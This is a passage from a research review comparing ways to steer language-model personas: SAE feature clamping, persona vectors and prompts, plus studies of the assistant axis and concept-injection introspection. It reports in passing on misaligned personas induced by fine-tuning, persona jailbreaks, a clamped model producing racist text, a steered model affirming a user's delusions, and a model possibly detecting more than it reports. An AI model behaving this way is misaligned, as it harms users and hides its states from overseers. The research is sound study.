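If the incidental differences are unrelated to each other, the second term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so it is about 8.5 times smaller with 72 pairs than with one. An SAE feature avoids this problem because its direction comes from training on far more text, and the examples only help the researcher find it. The Sonnet comparison is therefore decent evidence that features help when examples are scarce, but it doesn't show how they compare with a vector built from plenty of examples.

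### What AxBench measured

Wu and colleagues gave the rival methods more examples. Their benchmark, AxBench, uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them answers that include the concept and half ordinary answers. Each set of 144 costs less than a cent to produce.

To test a steering method, the team gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths, with replies of up to 128 tokens. They used five of the instructions to pick the best strength for that concept and the other five to test it. For the prompting method, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the team put that instruction before each request.

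A language model then graded every reply for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades and runs from 0 to 2. Louapre later adopted this score for his Eiffel Tower experiment.

| Method | What it does | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Adds an instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
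| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | Adds the decoder direction | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction that best detects the concept | 0.09 | 0.10 |

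The scores in the table are averages over the two layers. Fine-tuning all the weights of the 2B model, which the team tried for only 20 concepts, scored 0.68 on average. Prompting scored much higher on the larger model, but SAE steering scored about the same.

The SAE scores are very low, averaging about 0.17. By the same reasoning as for the Eiffel Tower scores, this means that more than four in five replies failed completely on at least one count. Difference-in-means vectors did only modestly better, winning 59% of the direct comparisons with SAE features according to the paper's table (the text gives 62%). Most of their advantage came from the earlier layer in each model.

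Wu and colleagues took AxBench's concepts from the labels of existing Gemma features. This favoured SAEs because every concept came with a feature, which a researcher looking for a particular persona can't count on. But it also put SAEs at a disadvantage, because a language model wrote the labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A feature with a wrong label gets a low score for failing to produce something it never represented.

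To see whether better selection would help, the team also used the training examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept. This raised detection from 0.70 to 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The split was even clearer for linear probes, which were among the best methods at detecting concepts and among the worst at steering. The gap between a feature's label and its effect is therefore not unique to SAEs.

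The difference-in-means vectors may also have been at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers that included the concept while the Gemma model wrote the ordinary ones. Any constant difference in style between the two models would end up in the vector, and averaging over more examples would not remove it.

### Better labels, and neighbouring features

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They used features they had matched to Stack Exchange tags, keeping up to 50 of the best matches from each of 11 forums. They dropped rare tags, as well as features with very low output scores, which measure whether a feature makes the model write the words the feature promotes. They then clamped each feature in Gemma-2-9B and chose its best strength using 20 AxBench instructions.

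Features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, which was about 0.6 on this model and more than three times the original SAE score. Prompting still scored higher, and it also improved on its own earlier score, possibly because "baseball" is easier to understand than a typical automatic label.

Jørgensen and Hansen's improvement probably comes from which features they used and how they labelled them. When they tested 100 random features with the usual Neuronpedia labels, the results were about as poor as in Wu and colleagues' AxBench. They also say Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept, so this can't explain much of the gap.

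The comparison with LoRA is looser than it sounds, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't retrain it on the new topics. LoRA might have improved with simpler labels, as prompting did. AxBench also starts with a concept and needs a feature for it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with all the features and keep the ones that match a tag well. Their results show that some features steer well, but someone who wants a particular persona has to start with the concept, as AxBench does, and may find that none of the good features matches it.

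Some of the steered replies are close to what a user might want. With a feature for alcohol clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and added a warning about excessive drinking, and the reply scored 1.5. Others are hard to grade. With an ornithology feature clamped, the model wrote a biography of Walt Disney as a "rather plain, mousey-looking bird" who grew up alongside finches and sparrows, and the judge gave the reply 0 for including ornithology.

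Clamping came close to prompting when graded only on whether the output included the concept. The remaining gap is therefore mostly in fluency and in following the instruction, which a strong clamp tends to damage. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research. They also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs, so better labels may not be enough on every model.

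Liu and colleagues compared SAE steering with a contrast vector, which is a difference in means computed from positive and negative answers. They didn't use AxBench. Their selection rule adds the nearest neighbours of the highest-ranked features, and the table gives success rates for the best of their four ranking methods, with and without those neighbours. Knowledge conflicts are questions where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

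| Model | Task | Unsteered | Contrast vector | Best SAE ranking | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Knowledge conflicts | 38.1% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Sentiment | 38.2% | 45.0% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | Less toxic text | 62.8% | 67.9% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Knowledge conflicts | 41.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 60.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Sentiment | 38.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
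| Gemma-2-2B | Less toxic text | 62.5% | 70.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% |

SAE steering beat the contrast vector in five of the six rows. Picking the best of four rankings after the fact somewhat inflates the SAE results, but the gaps on Llama are too big for that to explain them fully. Adding neighbours helped less, with gains of 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points across all the rankings on these two models. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, neighbours improved 11 of 12 results by at most 2.75 points and slightly worsened the other.

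These results conflict with AxBench less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues steered with many features at once. They chose the features using the same labelled examples that produced the contrast vector, and based each feature's strength on its average activation in those examples. The result is roughly the contrast vector with most of the irrelevant differences filtered out. An SAE seems to be quite good at this filtering, even if a single feature steers poorly on its own. But the study had no prompting baseline, and none of its tasks involved a persona.

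### Persona vectors

For personality traits, researchers often use a contrast vector called a persona vector. The recipe comes from Chen and colleagues (2025), who applied it to a few undesirable traits such as evil and sycophancy. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes a version with the following steps:

1. Write five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that encourage its opposite.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under both kinds of prompt.
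3. Have another model score the answers, and discard any that score below 50 out of 100 for showing the intended trait or for coherence.
4. Average the residual stream vectors over the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for the two groups, and subtract one average from the other.

If $\bar{\mathbf{x}}^{+}$ is the average for answers that show the trait and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}^{-}$ the average for the rest, the persona vector and the steered activation are

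$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}^{-} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

The same recipe works for roles and habits. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) gives the example of a vector built from the instructions "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". The filtering in step 3 matters because a model doesn't always follow its instructions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes this filtering as necessary for getting a meaningful direction.

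A persona vector differs from an SAE feature mainly in where its direction comes from. An SAE feature, such as the one for Lincoln, may have more to do with text *about* a person than with speaking as that person. A persona vector comes from answers the model gives while behaving as required, which is an advantage when giving it a persona.

The drawback is that the vector includes every other difference between the two sets of answers. If the model writes longer or more dramatic answers when told to be evil, the "evil" vector will also contain length and drama. An SAE can in principle separate these into different features, although a single feature may be too narrow to cover the whole trait.

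The recipe works fairly well regardless of which language model writes the contrasting instructions. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors for Llama 3 8B remained effective with instructions from different models, though larger models gave slightly better results. The recipe also scales to long lists of traits. Lu and colleagues built vectors for 240 traits, from "speculative" to "acerbic", and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes an audit of 53 traits at five strengths.

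Zhang and colleagues steered the Big Five personality traits in an 8B model using both SAE features and contrast vectors. Nearly all the questionnaire answers stayed valid when they used SAE features. Steering conscientiousness or extraversion with contrast vectors left about 20% of questions unanswered, and steering neuroticism this way left the model almost unable to produce meaningful output. The contrast vectors for conscientiousness and extraversion could also push each trait in only one direction.

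The result favors SAE features, but the two methods were not tested at comparable strengths. The team set the SAE features at 5 times their maximum after testing that this did little harm, but took the multiplier of 2 for the contrast vectors from earlier work. A vector that leaves the model unable to answer is probably too strong, and a lower multiplier might have worked. The contrast vector also had a marked effect on openness, which the SAE feature barely changed. A fair comparison would tune both methods to leave the same share of answers valid, then measure how much each changed the trait.

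### Directions from 406 fictional characters

In a contrast vector, a trait is either present or absent. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used graded scores instead. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain every answer. When asked whether it feels little concern for others, the model disagreed as Tony Soprano, explaining that he cares about his family, and strongly agreed as Logan Roy from *Succession*.

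They then gave the model these explanations as a description of whom to imitate, asked it ten unrelated questions, and recorded its activations. For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score *s*, and fitted the line

$$s \approx \mathbf{w} \cdot \bar{\mathbf{x}} + b$$

The vector **w** is the direction for that trait. The five directions overlapped little. They also cleanly separated adjectives for the high end of each trait from adjectives for the low end, though the team had not used these adjectives to find the directions.

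The directions worked less well for steering. In one test, the model had to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half of them outgoing ("I am the life of the party") and half reserved. Steering along the extraversion direction switched its choices from one set to the other. On open questions, such as describing a difficult decision, the steered answers looked much like the unsteered ones. When the prompt already described an outgoing character, steering had no observable effect even on the multiple-choice test.

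Frising and Balcells suggest that instructions in natural language may dominate changes to the activations. That conclusion may be too general, because they added the steering vector only at the last token of the prompt, which is an unusually limited way to steer. In the experiment with Qwen3.6-27B and hidden instructions to be dishonest, steering every token did largely overcome the prompt.

The method for finding the directions may also have been a problem. A regression finds the direction that best predicts a score, as a linear probe does, and in AxBench linear probes detected concepts well but steered worse than SAE features. Comparing the regression directions with simple differences between high and low scorers among the same 406 characters could provide a better test.

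### Which method suits a persona?

Of these methods, only a prompt can easily specify a full identity, including a name, a job, a childhood and a list of things the character refuses to discuss. Persona vectors and trait features control broad tendencies, and even the spoken role-play system that steers many features at once seems to rely on instructions for names and histories. No published test appears to give the same complete character to a prompt and to a clamp and then check name, history, knowledge and manner together. AxBench measures whether a concept appears in the text, and the Big Five studies measure traits.

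Over a long conversation, a clamp may work better than a system prompt because it acts on every token while it is on, whereas the prompt gets further back in the conversation and a user can argue with it. But the clamp's side effects also continue, and errors in earlier text can make later text worse. The scores above can't show which method works better over many turns, since AxBench grades single replies of up to 128 tokens and the personality tests use separate questions. Golden Gate Claude kept returning to one subject over many turns, which is different from keeping a consistent character.

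A trait's strength is easier to control with a vector or a clamp than with words, because a number can change by any amount, while "slightly more cheerful" is open to interpretation. Studies of emotion provide some evidence for this. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), human raters found steadily more of the target emotion in the text as the vector got stronger. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reports the same pattern with GPT-4o as the judge and 80 scenarios per emotion.

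Neither result comes from SAE features, though. Being able to adjust the strength finely also doesn't guarantee fine control of the behaviour. Frising and Balcells found that extraversion scores moved in uneven steps as the strength rose. In AxBench, raising the strength always made replies follow the instruction less well, and in the earlier layers it eventually made the concept less present too.

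Prompts are also easier to set up. A prompt takes a minute to write and works on models whose weights are private, though the model has to process the extra text in every conversation. Building a persona vector requires generating a batch of answers and having access to the model's activations. Lu and colleagues generated 2,400 answers with each trait encouraged and 2,400 with it discouraged, but *Persona Matters* describes a much smaller set.

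Using an SAE feature takes little compute if somebody has already published an SAE for the right model and layer. Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole search for most forums within 24 hours on a single server. Otherwise someone has to train an SAE first, which makes sense only if the SAE will be used for many concepts. Once a researcher has a direction, applying it takes almost no compute with either method.

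For a known character in an ordinary application, a prompt is the sensible first choice. A persona vector is worth trying when the strength of a trait needs to be adjustable or the prompt keeps losing its effect. It's hard to name a case where clamping a single feature would be the best way to produce a persona that someone can already describe.

### Finding traits nobody asked for

Every comparison so far starts with a trait or concept that somebody has already named. This leaves out the main reason for using an SAE, which is that its features can reveal abstractions researchers would not have thought to specify. The Sonnet team expected this to be the features' main value and regarded steering performance as secondary.

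The toxic persona feature is the best example. Researchers at OpenAI found it by comparing GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning, without naming a persona first. The SAE split the change into parts that the team could interpret by reading training text and test one at a time. Taking the difference in average activations might well have given them a vector that steered the model towards the same behaviour, but it would have been a single unlabelled direction.

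Persona vectors can't be used to find a persona nobody suspected, because building one starts with writing a prompt that describes the trait. Nobody would have written prompts for "characters from pretraining who resemble a comic-book villain" without already suspecting that such characters were involved. The same is true of the contemplative voice that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found in Qwen by turning up a feature labelled as a self-disclaimer.

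This is a strong argument for SAEs, and a low AxBench score does little to weaken it, because a feature can reveal what has changed in a model even if clamping it produces clumsy text. Once researchers know what they are looking for, they can switch to a better method of control. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) describes a method that builds a steering vector for an unwanted persona, from either average activations or SAE features, and then searches for a fluent prompt that steers the model away from that persona.

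An SAE can still miss a persona. The persona could have no feature at all, like many of the London boroughs in the largest Sonnet SAE, or be spread over features with unhelpful labels. Discovery also doesn't require an SAE: Lu and colleagues found their assistant axis without one and without naming it beforehand, although they had to supply the roles.

AxBench can't measure any of this, because it gives every method the concept's name. A more relevant benchmark would train several models to have different hidden personas and give researchers a fixed amount of time to identify them. Some teams would have an SAE, others only prompts and averaged activations. The score would depend on how many personas each team found and how many it wrongly reported, not on how well it could steer.

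## What does clamping show about how the model represents its own persona?

Researchers clamp features to learn how a model works as well as to control it. But even if turning a feature down makes the assistant persona disappear, that alone isn't enough evidence to conclude that the model uses the feature to represent the persona.

### The assistant feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found several features that were active on many prompts in Sonnet's chat format. Many of these features respond to dialogue or chatbots.

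One feature was active especially consistently. In ordinary text, it activates on mentions of assistants and on dialogue with labelled speakers, such as a job interview or a computer game character's lines. When the team clamped it to −2 times its highest observed activation, the model dropped its assistant persona and answered questions more like a human. The team speculates that the feature plays an important role in representing that persona.

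The team's interpretation is speculative because a negative clamp does more than remove the feature. If the feature is at its maximum, *m*, when the model reads a chat prompt, clamping it to −2*m* shifts the activations by −3*m* along the feature's direction, and only the first third of that shift removes the feature. The human manner could come from the removal or from the additional shift, and the team doesn't report a clamp at zero, which would separate the two.

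The feature might also represent the chat format rather than the character. A model that no longer treated the prompt as a dialogue with an assistant would presumably imitate ordinary text, most of which humans wrote, so the assistant would disappear whether the feature represented the format or the character. We could check by having the model play a pirate in the same format and applying the same clamp. If the pirate's manner disappeared too, the feature would be less specific to the assistant.

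### Robots, consciousness and ghosts

The team searched, without clamping, for features that are active on innocuous questions about Sonnet itself but not on a question about the weather. The strongest related to robots, destructive AI, consciousness, moral agency, emotions, entrapment, and ghosts or spirits. The team suggests that the model's representation of its assistant character draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphized.

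Templeton and colleagues caution that an active feature for dangerous AI doesn't imply that the model has malicious goals, and that an active feature for consciousness doesn't imply that it is conscious. A model may use a feature for emotions to generate a statement that it has none. Their list of features related to the self includes one for inanimate objects that show desires or sentience and another for inanimate objects that lack them. Both could be useful to a model whether its output affirmed or denied that it has emotions.

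The weather question is also a weak control. It removes features that respond to the chat format but not those that respond to AI as a topic, which might be just as active if the user asked about a robot in a film. Asking the same questions about a fictional AI would help show which features concern the model itself.

### From intervention to representation

Many claims about persona features rest on a short argument:

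1. Clamping feature F produces behaviour P.
2. Therefore, the model uses F to represent P.

If clamping a feature changes what a model says about itself, the feature doesn't necessarily represent the model's own persona. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Sonnet claim to be the bridge, but the unclamped model has no such self-description for the feature to represent. The clamp showed that a strong enough push along one direction is sufficient to produce the claim, but the model may never activate the feature that strongly without clamping.

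Even when clamping a feature produces a behavior, that feature may not be necessary for it, because clamping a different one may work too. In one of Templeton and colleagues' tests, a user asked Sonnet to forget a word. The model can't do this, but it normally says that it has. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply, and clamping it to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it can't forget things. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

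Two other kinds of evidence can help.

| Evidence | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Strong clamp | Sets F well outside its usual range | Pushing on F can produce P |
| Ablation | Sets F to zero where it is normally active | F contributes to P in that context |
| Natural activation | Records F without intervening | F is present when P occurs |

Three kinds of evidence support the interpretation of Sonnet's addition feature. It is active on the names of functions that add numbers, even when a function only calls another one that does the adding. When the model has to run such code, the feature is among the ten with the highest attribution, which estimates the effect of ablating a feature. Clamping it on in code that does something else makes the model respond as if the code were adding. For the assistant feature, the evidence covers when it activates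 naturally and what a strong negative clamp does, but not how much the feature contributes at its usual level.

The effect of ablating a feature depends on the context. Sonnet's California feature mattered a great deal in the earlier question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played, but ablating it had little effect when the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. A persona feature could likewise matter when a user asks who the model is and do almost nothing while the model writes a recipe. A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one, because other features may carry the same information.

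Different kinds of evidence can also conflict. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on bad advice, the features whose activation rose most were not the ones that worked best for steering. A feature can therefore become more active as the character changes without having much effect on it. A feature that can cause misalignment also doesn't necessarily sustain it, since some of the best features for causing misalignment failed to remove it.

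### Slurs and self-condemnation

In one of Anthropic's experiments, clamping a feature seems to have left the model's original persona in place. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, and Sonnet alternated between racist screeds and attacks on itself for writing them. It described its own output as "racist hate speech from a deplorable bot" and wrote that it should be eliminated from the internet. The team found this unnerving, partly because it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts".

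The clamp may have produced the slurs while the rest of the assistant persona, including its objection to racism, kept working. The model's description of itself as a bot fits this explanation. But the self-criticism is also hateful, and a feature for hatred could make the model abuse whatever it is writing about. After a few sentences of its own racist text, that could well be itself. The single published example can't distinguish between these explanations. One test would be to give an unclamped model the same screed as its own unfinished reply and see whether it continues with a calm apology or the same self-loathing.

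### Models that correct themselves while steered

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of control for changes of subject in a larger study, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain 38 everyday matters, such as how to calculate a probability. They steered each model at every token of its answer by adding the direction of a randomly chosen SAE feature unrelated to the question. They set the strength for each feature so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 on average.

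Sometimes the model stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and started again. When a feature for body positions was turned up, Llama 3.3 70B began its explanation of probability by describing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation, though it included an irrelevant law of optics. The score rose from 0 on the first attempt to 75 on the second.

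Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models each improved on their first attempt in less than 1% of steered answers. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 answers. The judge counted only explicit restarts, not answers that drifted back to the question without one.

One possible explanation is that the model detects the steering in its own activations. Another is that it recognizes that the text it has just written is off topic. To test this, the team took the openings of steered answers and gave them to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own reply.

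| | Steering still on | Same opening, no steering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that restarted | 2–3% | 7–13.5% |
| Restarts that succeeded | About 50% | About 95% |

The off-topic text was enough to trigger a restart, and steering made restarts rarer and less successful. The correction therefore doesn't require the model to detect the steering.

It is harder to explain how the model then stays on topic while the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues compared relevance scores under three conditions, using 447 answers in which the model had recovered. Steered text scored 8.7 with nothing before it and 30.4 when it followed a passage of good, unsteered explanation. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement, and the researchers suggest that the wording of the correction or some internal mechanism may account for the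 rest. Selection may also contribute, because an answer counted as a recovery only if its last attempt had improved on the first.

The team also looked for features involved in the correction. It compared answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one, and found 26 features whose activation differed. Clamping all 26 to zero during steering reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and barely changed the quality of first attempts. Ablating random features with similar activation didn't reduce successful corrections. A strong clamp can't provide this kind of evidence, which came from removing features that were already active. The 26 features evidently contribute to restarts, but three-quarters of the restarts still happened with them set to zero.

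The team did not steer the models towards personas, so the experiment shows only that a steered model can keep its understanding of the user's request and its habit of correcting mistakes. If the same is true of a persona clamp, the assistant's aims can persist even when the clamp changes what it writes. This may have happened when Louapre's steered Llama wrote that it was the Eiffel Tower and then denied it.

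The SAE for Llama 3.3 70B reads layer 50, but the team steered at layer 33 because this gave better results. This is odd because a direction from one layer may not mean the same thing in another. Vectors built from Wikipedia text led to successful corrections at almost the same rate (3.6%), so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the layer mismatch.

### Can a model notice an injected concept?

Experiments on "concept injection" test more directly whether a model can detect a change in its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models that he might inject a thought into their activations, then asked whether they noticed one. He made each of 50 concept vectors by recording the model's activations on a request to talk about a word and subtracting the average for other words. He added the vector to the model's activations from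 just before the question until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, so that it couldn't infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice an injection. The vectors also didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the result. The model noticed random vectors only when they were larger, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100.

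Priming the model made a big difference. When Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. A clamped model is therefore unlikely to tell the user that anything is wrong in an ordinary chat, where it has had no warning.

Later studies agree that models can detect injections but disagree about what this involves. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could often tell that something was unusual without identifying it, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that detecting an injection and identifying the concept depend on largely separate mechanisms.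 *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but questions whether this requires them to represent their own states. The models might only be sensitive to irregular activations and report the irregularity.

Some experiments try to stop the injected vector from influencing the wording of the answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026), a study of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, uses the vector to shift the model's earlier activations but turns it off while the model writes its reply. Any sign of the injection in the reply must then come from those altered activations.

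A model's denial that it noticed anything is weak evidence that it didn't, because the answer also depends on the persona giving it. Lindsey found that base models reported correct detections no more often than false alarms, so post-training seems to matter. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing directions associated with refusal improved detection by 53% without meaningfully increasing false alarms, so the ordinary assistant may detect more than it reports.

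Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests why a clamped model may defend its strange output. He put an unlikely word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason. A clamp applied at every token changes the earlier activations in the same way. This might be part of why Golden Gate Claude denied being obsessed with the bridge, although nobody has tested it on that model.

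### Where the assistant sits among other characters

Lu and colleagues studied the assistant persona by averaging a model's activations in each of 275 roles. They computed these role vectors from the model's answers to 240 questions under five different prompts, leaving out answers that didn't express the role well enough. A role got two vectors if the model sometimes played it fully and sometimes kept its AI identity.

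They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. The first direction is the one that runs from fantastical characters to consultants. The ranking of roles along it was very similar across the three models, with pairwise correlations above 0.92. With the most extreme roles on each direction placed at 0 and 1, the default assistant was within 0.03 of one end of the first direction, but at least 0.27 from either end of the next nine.

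For their experiments, the team used a simpler vector, the "Assistant Axis". If $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{asst}}$ is the average activation for the default assistant and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the fully played roles, the axis is

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{asst}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{roles}}$$

At the middle layer, its cosine similarity to the first principal component was above 0.71 in every model.

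A model's position on this axis also changes without any steering. In simulated conversations about coding or writing, the models stayed close to the assistant's usual position. They drifted away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply. The clamp experiments on Sonnet provide no such evidence from unsteered conversations.

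The team tested the axis with a gentle relative of clamping, called activation capping. With **v** rescaled to length 1, and a threshold τ close to the default assistant's average, each activation becomes

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \max(\tau - \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x},\ 0)\,\mathbf{v}$$

If τ is 5 and the activation's projection onto the axis is 3, capping adds 2**v**. If the projection is 7, capping changes nothing. Capping only raises the projection to a value that the model often reaches by itself, unlike a clamp at −2 or 10 times a feature's maximum.

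Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, without lowering the model's overall performance on four tests of ability. It also worked in replays of long conversations. In one, an uncapped Qwen told a user with delusions that they were "touching the edges of something real", while the capped model responded with appropriate caution. To get useful effects, the team had to cap several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

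### One direction, or a pattern over many features?

These results support two accounts of how the model represents a persona. It may use a single direction that measures how much of the persona is present, or a pattern of many features, each at its own level.

For any two personas, the pictures are compatible. Suppose that feature *i* has an average activation of $p_i$ in persona P and $q_i$ in persona Q. Leaving out reconstruction error, the difference between their average activations is

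$$\bar{\mathbf{x}}_P - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_Q = (p_1 - q_1)\,\mathbf{d}_1 + (p_2 - q_2)\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + (p_F - q_F)\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

The Assistant Axis is a single vector whether the assistant differs from other personas in one feature or a thousand, so being able to compute the axis is not evidence that the model stores the assistant as one feature.

The pictures differ once there are many personas. If one direction were enough, all the role vectors would lie close to a line. In the models Lu and colleagues studied, between 4 and 19 directions were needed to account for 70% of the variation among roles, which is still few compared with thousands of dimensions. The count also depends on the roles, which a language model helped to choose.

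The best evidence for the view that a model represents its persona along one direction is that the first component was very similar in three different models, and that moving along it changed how readily they gave up their assistant identity. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o also supports this view, because changing that feature alone could increase or suppress misalignment.

But a position on the axis doesn't specify a character, so something else has to determine which one appears. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, yet Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing a demon. Steering away from the assistant also led to different characters in different models. Qwen tended to invent a human life, Gemma more often took on a nonhuman identity, and Llama did both about equally often.

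The fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the model represents its persona as a pattern across a group of features. In Vetter and colleagues' misaligned models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal, empathy and assistant identity became less active. A small fraction of features accounted for most of the total change, but these were still a group, with some increasing and others decreasing. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that subtracting three features together ruined Qwen's recipes, which shows that we cannot always predict a group's effect from its members.

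The evidence fits a combination of the two pictures. One direction roughly tracks how far the model has moved from its default persona, and a pattern over many features determines which persona it has adopted.

This would also explain why clamping one feature is a blunt way to change a persona. Suppose that switching personas normally raises ten features by 1 each, and that their directions are perpendicular and of length 1. The difference between the personas is then a vector of length √10. Raising just one feature by *k* moves the model only *k*/√10 along that vector, so covering the full distance requires *k* = 10. That feature has then risen ten times as much as it normally would, while the other nine haven't changed. Real features overlap and differ in importance, so the numbers are only illustrative.

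Lu and colleagues doubt that even their axis captures the whole assistant persona. They think it likely that the persona doesn't correspond neatly to a linear direction, and that parts of it are in the model's weights without appearing explicitly in its activations. A clamp changes only the activations, so it could alter how those parts behave without revealing where they are.
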